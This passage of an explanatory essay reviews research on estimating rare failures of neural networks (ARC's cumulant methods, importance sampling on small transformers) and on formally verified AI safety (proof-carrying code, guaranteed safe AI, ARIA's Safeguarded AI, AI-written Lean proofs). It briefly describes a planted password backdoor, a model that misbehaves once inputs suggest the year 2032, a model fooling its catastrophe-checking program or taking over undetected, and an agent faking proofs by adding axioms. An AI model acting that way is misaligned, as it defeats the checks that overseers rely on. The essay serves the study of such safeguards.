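2. At each weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
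3. At each ReLU layer, treat every neuron's input as normally distributed and calculate the mean and variance of its output. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the probability that the first is on and the probability that the second is on.
4. Continue to the last layer and return the means.

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain verifiers, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is small enough to check by hand. With standard normal inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent and both have variance 2. Each ReLU then has an average output of 1/√π, or about 0.564, so the average of f is exactly 2/√π, or about 1.128. If a second layer computes ReLU(f − 1), the method treats f as normally distributed with mean 1.128 and variance 1.363, which gives an average of 0.533. The true average is 0.526. The two differ because f is never negative and so cannot be normally distributed.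 Including the third-order cumulant gives 0.523, which roughly halves the error.

In a wide network, each neuron adds up many terms, so its input is closer to normally distributed. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, but they had to treat variances specially to achieve this. The shortcut in step 3 causes little error for two different neurons, because their covariance is typically only about 1/√n. A neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so using the shortcut there would leave an error that extra width could not remove. When they switched off this correction and a related one, the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

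Higher orders take much more computation because the cumulants of order K form a table with nᴷ entries, where n is the width. For K = 3 and n = 256, that is 16.8 million entries. When K is 3 or more, the table can be stored in a factorised form whose size grows only as nᴷ⁻¹, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n.

### How much faster than sampling?

Running one of these networks takes about n² operations, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the factorised method needs only n/ε², which is n times less. The theorem has several conditions:

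- The weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 2/n.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width n grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to it and use it in their main tests.
- The target ε² is at most about 1/n², but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n.

For less precise estimates, the basic method has been proved only to match sampling. The theorem also concerns the average error over random choices of the weights, so the estimate for one particular network could be worse. It describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before the method outperforms sampling.

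They therefore tested it on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers and a width of 256, the squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was usually 10 to 100 times lower and sometimes more than 100 times lower. Sampling with more evenly spread points improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

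The advantage shrinks with depth. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It also did badly on narrow networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while sampling's error does not grow with depth. Their comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in their current code, minor operations outside the main matrix calculations take up most of the running time.

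The method was especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, the networks had three ReLU layers followed by a layer that outputs 1 if a neuron's input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The method was given about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The method's error stayed below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

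### Random weights and trained weights

All of those networks had random weights, so they did nothing useful. Training gives the weights structure, which can break the assumptions behind the method. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as a key unsolved problem, along with very deep networks and narrow ones.

The researchers tried once to use the method for training. They trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, using cumulants to estimate the training loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network's weights stopped being random. They propose separating the weights into a part that training has selected and a part that can still be treated as random, but they have not yet worked out how.

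ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. Even for these networks, it does not expect cumulant propagation to work, because the trained weights can make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones. It can record the extra structure as an explanation during training, but in 2025 it was still looking for an efficient way to turn that explanation into an estimate.

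ARC's standard for an explanation is strict, and Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, says it cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to that standard. In the discussion below his essay *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he says that explaining the models in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, one of which has only 432 parameters.

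### Rare outputs of language models

Estimates of rare events matter for safety because a failure that almost never happens in testing can become common in use. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Testers could try to fake documents from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies. With a good estimator, they could instead randomise the details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a few of the resulting inputs might be convincing. Suppose the model has three neurons that each check one detail, and it misbehaves if all three are active. An estimator that used this structure could give a positive probability of misbehaviour even if nobody found an input that triggers it.

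Experiments on trained language models have so far dealt with much simpler events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied small transformers with one, two and four layers. The study used random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish words, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have produced no examples of the event.

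Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution q that makes the target token more likely, then correct for the change:

probability of the token = average over q of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model picks the token, otherwise 0),

where p is the original distribution. The simpler method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations that work only together.

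A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on random inputs and splits the final internal vector from each run into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. From 65,536 runs this gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

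Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the baseline. The baseline was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The simpler importance sampling method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

So the methods that search for examples beat the one that reasons about internal values. Wu and Hilton still see a long-term case for reasoning about internal values, because search can be infeasible. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit result. But we can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of that result at 2⁻²⁵⁶. Methods based on internal values could also offer a new way to train a model against rare failures,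 by adjusting the weights to lower the estimate. Lowering an importance sampling estimate in this way amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

### A second look at the ranking

The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton used a loss of

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate that is ten times too low costs 6.7, while one that is ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs an infinite amount, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens.

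Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. On the same models and inputs, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

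They also introduce a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal values and approaches the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the samples where the target token is closest to being the model's output, then creates variations of them for the next stage. If a tenth of the samples survive each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. This method was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on all three models, as measured by squared error on a logarithmic scale. But quadratic logit decomposition did better when the loss penalised underestimates heavily, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

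Both methods probably err because they assume too little structure. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to treating the two parts of the internal vector as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Their own method severely underestimated some probabilities on hexadecimal strings, which they attribute to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution. The default assumption of no further structure can therefore fail badly even in models with at most four layers.

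The events in these experiments are also far from the failures people worry about. If a single token were dangerous, a filter could block it. Serious failures are more likely to involve long responses or a series of actions, which Wu and Hilton leave for future work. They also used artificial inputs, choosing each token independently of the others.

### Structure that someone has hidden

A heuristic explanation can be badly wrong if the search for structure behind it misses something. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three conditions that each hold for one input in a million, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that all three hold. But if someone has planted a password in the model that triggers all three at once, and it appears in one input in a million, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Three million ordinary tests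 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

An estimate, unlike the guarantee from a compact proof, can be wrong without warning if the explanation it relies on leaves something out. Efficient methods may be unable to find a backdoor, so Hilton accepts that the estimator may need an explanation that describes the backdoor.

ARC's answer is to build the explanation while the network is being trained. In this version of the principle, an explaining algorithm follows every step of training and records structure as it forms. It may take about as long as the training itself. If training introduces a backdoor, the algorithm has access to the steps that created it. This is a reasonable answer for a developer who controls the whole of training, but it offers much less to someone who has downloaded finished weights from a stranger, even though that person has the most reason to fear a backdoor.

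The estimator also cannot check that the explanation is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the explaining algorithm comes with a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness in training. Requiring explanations that the estimator can check would mean multiplying its allowed time by the number of parameters, which would be infeasible for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Whether explanations are affordable

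The remaining worry is that explanations may exist but take far too long to find. Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. He points out that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result they have met. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so that a process like gradient descent could find explanations for what gradient descent has produced. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

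If the explaining algorithm took as long as training, it would double the cost of a model. ARC considers that a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe, though competing developers might disagree. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training.

He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including those trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out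 within 6 to 12 months.

Real-world data is a separate difficulty because some of what a model learns has no explanation inside the model. A language model can learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but nothing in its weights explains why Canberra is the capital. Any explanation of the model's accuracy has to include such facts as assumptions. "The model is honest" must not be one of those assumptions, because that is what people want to check. ARC hopes to separate what a model has learned about the world from the machinery that uses it, but Christiano lists this among the goals ARC has not yet reached.

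Heuristic explanations need a specification too. An estimator can calculate the probability of a catastrophe only if some program defines which outputs are catastrophic, and ARC notes that a model smarter than this program could learn to fool it. Christiano suggests asking for the probability that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. He thinks reliable answers would be a huge advance, but acknowledges that a model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

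## Can the proof be about the system around the network?

People can sometimes check what a network produces even when they cannot explain or verify the network itself. For example, a verifier can examine a program the network writes, and engineers can try to prove that a car it steers stays on the road for every command within certain limits. Some researchers would therefore treat the network as a black box and prove properties of its outputs or their possible effects.

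### Proof-carrying code

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. The user states a rule that a program must obey, and the producer, whom the user need not trust, sends the program with a formal proof that it does. Before running the program, the user's machine verifies the proof with a small trusted checker, which rejects the program if any step is wrong.

Suppose an AI system writes the control program for a heater, and the power must always lie between 0 and 10. The program can work out its preferred power r in any way, as long as it ends with

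power = min(10, max(0, r)).

The proof then needs three steps:

1. max(0, r) is at least 0 for every number r.
2. The smaller of 10 and a number that is at least 0 is also at least 0.
3. The smaller of 10 and any number is at most 10.

The checker only has to check that each step is an instance of a rule it already contains. It doesn't matter how the program chose r or what the programmer intended.

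In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose controlling powerful AI in this way. They point out that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. For example, proofs in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, can be checked by a program of only 300 lines of Python. In their scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people decide on the specification with AI's help. Secure hardware would enforce the rules, so that a graphics processor, a drone or a DNA synthesiser would not carry out any instruction that lacked a valid proof of safety.

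They expect people to deploy mostly ordinary programs rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code. This is plausible for tasks that have a short algorithm. However, the automatic extraction method MIPS succeeded on only about half of a set of small tasks, and nobody has written an ordinary program that does what a large language model does.

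According to the paper's subtitle, this is the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that matches people in every area. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. But a system can be safe even if nobody has found a proof, and the shortest proof may be far too long to find or check. The theorem also covers only violations that the formal description can express.

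### World model, specification and verifier

The heater's rule concerns only the program's output, but most serious harms depend on what an output does in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the notation used so far, the strictest version requires that

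for every x in X and every world w that the model allows, ψ(the outcome of f(x) in w) holds.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 4 in one column is not equivalent to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
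| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with networks standing in for some concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by outputs |
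| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by internal states as well |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
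| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A formal proof that failure is impossible counts as level 9, and people don't have to read it if they can trust the checker. By this measure, the robustness proofs for the image classifier VGG16 have a level 9 verifier and a level 3 specification. They have no world model because they concern only the classifier's scores.

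A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps and 37 per cent over a million. The value of ε has to come from observation, so the guarantee is still subject to the limits of testing.

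Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but if the list is too broad, the system can hardly act. A car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could never drive past one, since the pedestrian might step out at the last moment. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup when observations contradict the world model.

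None of this requires explaining the network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead extract an understandable strategy from the network and prove properties of that strategy. But they note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and suspect that modelling the world will often be easier than explaining the network. Which is easier will vary by domain.

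### A car in a crosswind

This approach works best when a network controls a machine whose behaviour follows known equations. The network and the machine form a closed loop, because each command changes the machine's state, which determines the network's next input. A proof has to cover the whole sequence of steps, since small errors could build up.

The car that Daggitt and colleagues used to demonstrate their language, Vehicle, shows how this can be done. Let p be the car's distance from the centre of the road in metres, v its sideways speed and w the push from the wind. One step later, these become

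w′ = w + a change of at most 1 in either direction

p′ = p + v + w′

v′ = v + f(s′, s),

where s and s′ are the old and new sensor readings, each within 0.25 of the true position. Assume that a verifier has proved the condition from that example, |f(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 for all readings up to 3.25 metres from the centre. Now suppose that the car is on the road and that |p + v + w| < 2.

1. The next position p′ is p + v + w plus the change in the wind, so |p′| < 3. The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is still on it.
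2. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new value of the sum is p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + f(s′, s).
3. Using the sensor readings in place of the true positions changes 2p′ − p by at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The new sum is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 in size.

The car is now back in the situation it started from, so the same argument applies to every later step. A single inequality about a small network therefore gives a guarantee with no time limit.

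The guarantee depends on the assumptions about the wind, the sensor and the car. If the wind changes by 1.5 in one step, the car can end up half a metre off the road. In the model, the car is also a point with no width, and steering takes effect immediately. The proof is valid despite these gaps, so checking it would not reveal them.

The condition |p + v + w| < 2 makes the proof short. For complicated machines, people may be unable to find such a condition by hand. Engineers can then train a second network to supply one and check it with a verifier.

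### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government. The programme has been running since mid-2024. According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, it originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

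ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for applications. One team studies how AI could coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the learning method involved because it lacked safety guarantees.

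In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand just before it was due to choose a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the existing projects will run to their scheduled end. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. A gatekeeper also can't protect anyone from people who run a model without one. ARIA had hoped that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, but it now considers that hope disproved.

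According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Teams are due to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results. The programme ends in late 2027.

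Its results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects includes 22 theory projects. One application team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of drug supply chains. ARIA is still building and testing the toolkit. The gatekeeper remains largely untried because the strand meant to develop it was cancelled.

### How cheap have proofs become?

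ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, estimates that verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. That is more than half a working day per line of code, and few software projects could devote that much work to verification. AI has rapidly reduced the work required.

ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models received only a specification and had to produce a program with a valid proof. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs in the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. By 2026 agents were verifying real software:

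- Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.
- In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software in a language designed for verification, and the prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions.
- *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel agents moved the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks. The original took about six person-years, although translating an existing proof is easier than inventing one.
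- For *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify cryptographic code from the messaging app Signal. As Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains, its agents worked on the compiled program, so unlike the seL4 team originally, they did not have to assume the compiler was correct. They wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's mathematics, and another 5.3 million to show that the processor instructions match it.

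The project took four weeks. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* notes that it covered only parts of the protocol, and quotes a researcher as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software. Agents drafted the formal description of the processor and Linux that the proof relies on. If that description is wrong, the theorem may not hold for a real machine.

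Mathematics has seen similar progress. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, another DeepMind system, resolved long-standing open problems on its own, with a computer checking every proof. Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would soon transform automated theorem proving. Finding the proof is becoming less of a bottleneck in verifying written code.

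These advances help much less with proofs about a network's weights. A better search cannot find a short proof where none exists, and the weights lack the designed structure that makes code easier to reason about. Making proofs easier to produce therefore strengthens the case for asking AI to write verifiable software, but it does not make the AI itself verifiable.

They also make the specification more important. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes that a successful Lean check shows correctness only relative to the stated theorem and whatever it depends on. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. An agent could also add the conclusion as an axiom, so the framework runs agents in isolation and audits the axioms behind each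 proof. For Signal, human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat (2026). The researchers also put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that the altered versions were unsafe.

Verified code can limit what a language model does. *PerMIT* (2026) protects the memory an agent keeps between tasks from attackers who might try to corrupt it. Its Lean proofs hold for any strategy the agent might follow, so they apply to models of any size, with any weights. But they cover only a single user, and the version for several organisations sharing information has no machine-checked proof. The proofs also concern only the integrity of the memory and of the actions based on it, which is much narrower than good behaviour in general.

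### Biology, people and other missing models

Dickson (2024) argues in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but the tool could not show that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. He cites one analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

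The gap is much wider in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers that require a proof of safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a detailed simulation of the human body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

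Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the laws of physics are not enough and suggest inferring the starting conditions from observations, with cautious allowances for unknowns. That is sensible, but the allowances could easily be too wide for the verifier to prove anything.

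Proving how a model will affect society may be even harder. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, we would have to know who will read it, where they will repeat it and what they already believe. Even a true statement can mislead people when repeated out of context, so checking the text alone is not enough.

One of two general replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them accurate enough for a proof. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time examining the threats directly.

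The other reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. But a system can predict well without containing a model that people can inspect. A safety proof also has to rule out every harmful plan, which requires more than finding one that works.

Restricting the claims to narrow domains is a more convincing answer. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that cannot make listed pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. Neither requires a simulation of the human body. A verified program could compare each DNA order with the list, but it would miss a harmful sequence that nobody had listed. New pathogens are a large part of what people fear from AI.

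Cybersecurity suits this approach because engineers can describe a processor's instructions far more exactly than they can describe a cell. In a US defence programme from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. But proving that a program resists attack is much easier than proving that it will never harm anything else, which would require a description of everything else. ARIA estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from those that rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers, which verified software would do little to prevent.

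Dickson also points out that a customer cannot tell whether the machine they are using is the one in the proof. He saw no way to check this for a chatbot on a distant server, but proofs of inference have since made it possible, at least for the weights. These proofs do not help with a DNA synthesiser, where someone would have to inspect the hardware for hidden changes and manufacturing defects.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools, but doubts that such tools can replace AI systems that act for themselves. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming ordinary software in the areas where machine learning is strongest. He adds that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this by requiring all sufficiently powerful hardware to refuse to run code that lacks a safety proof.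 That would take a worldwide standard for chips and operating systems, and ARIA doubts that countries will agree in time on even a gatekeeper.
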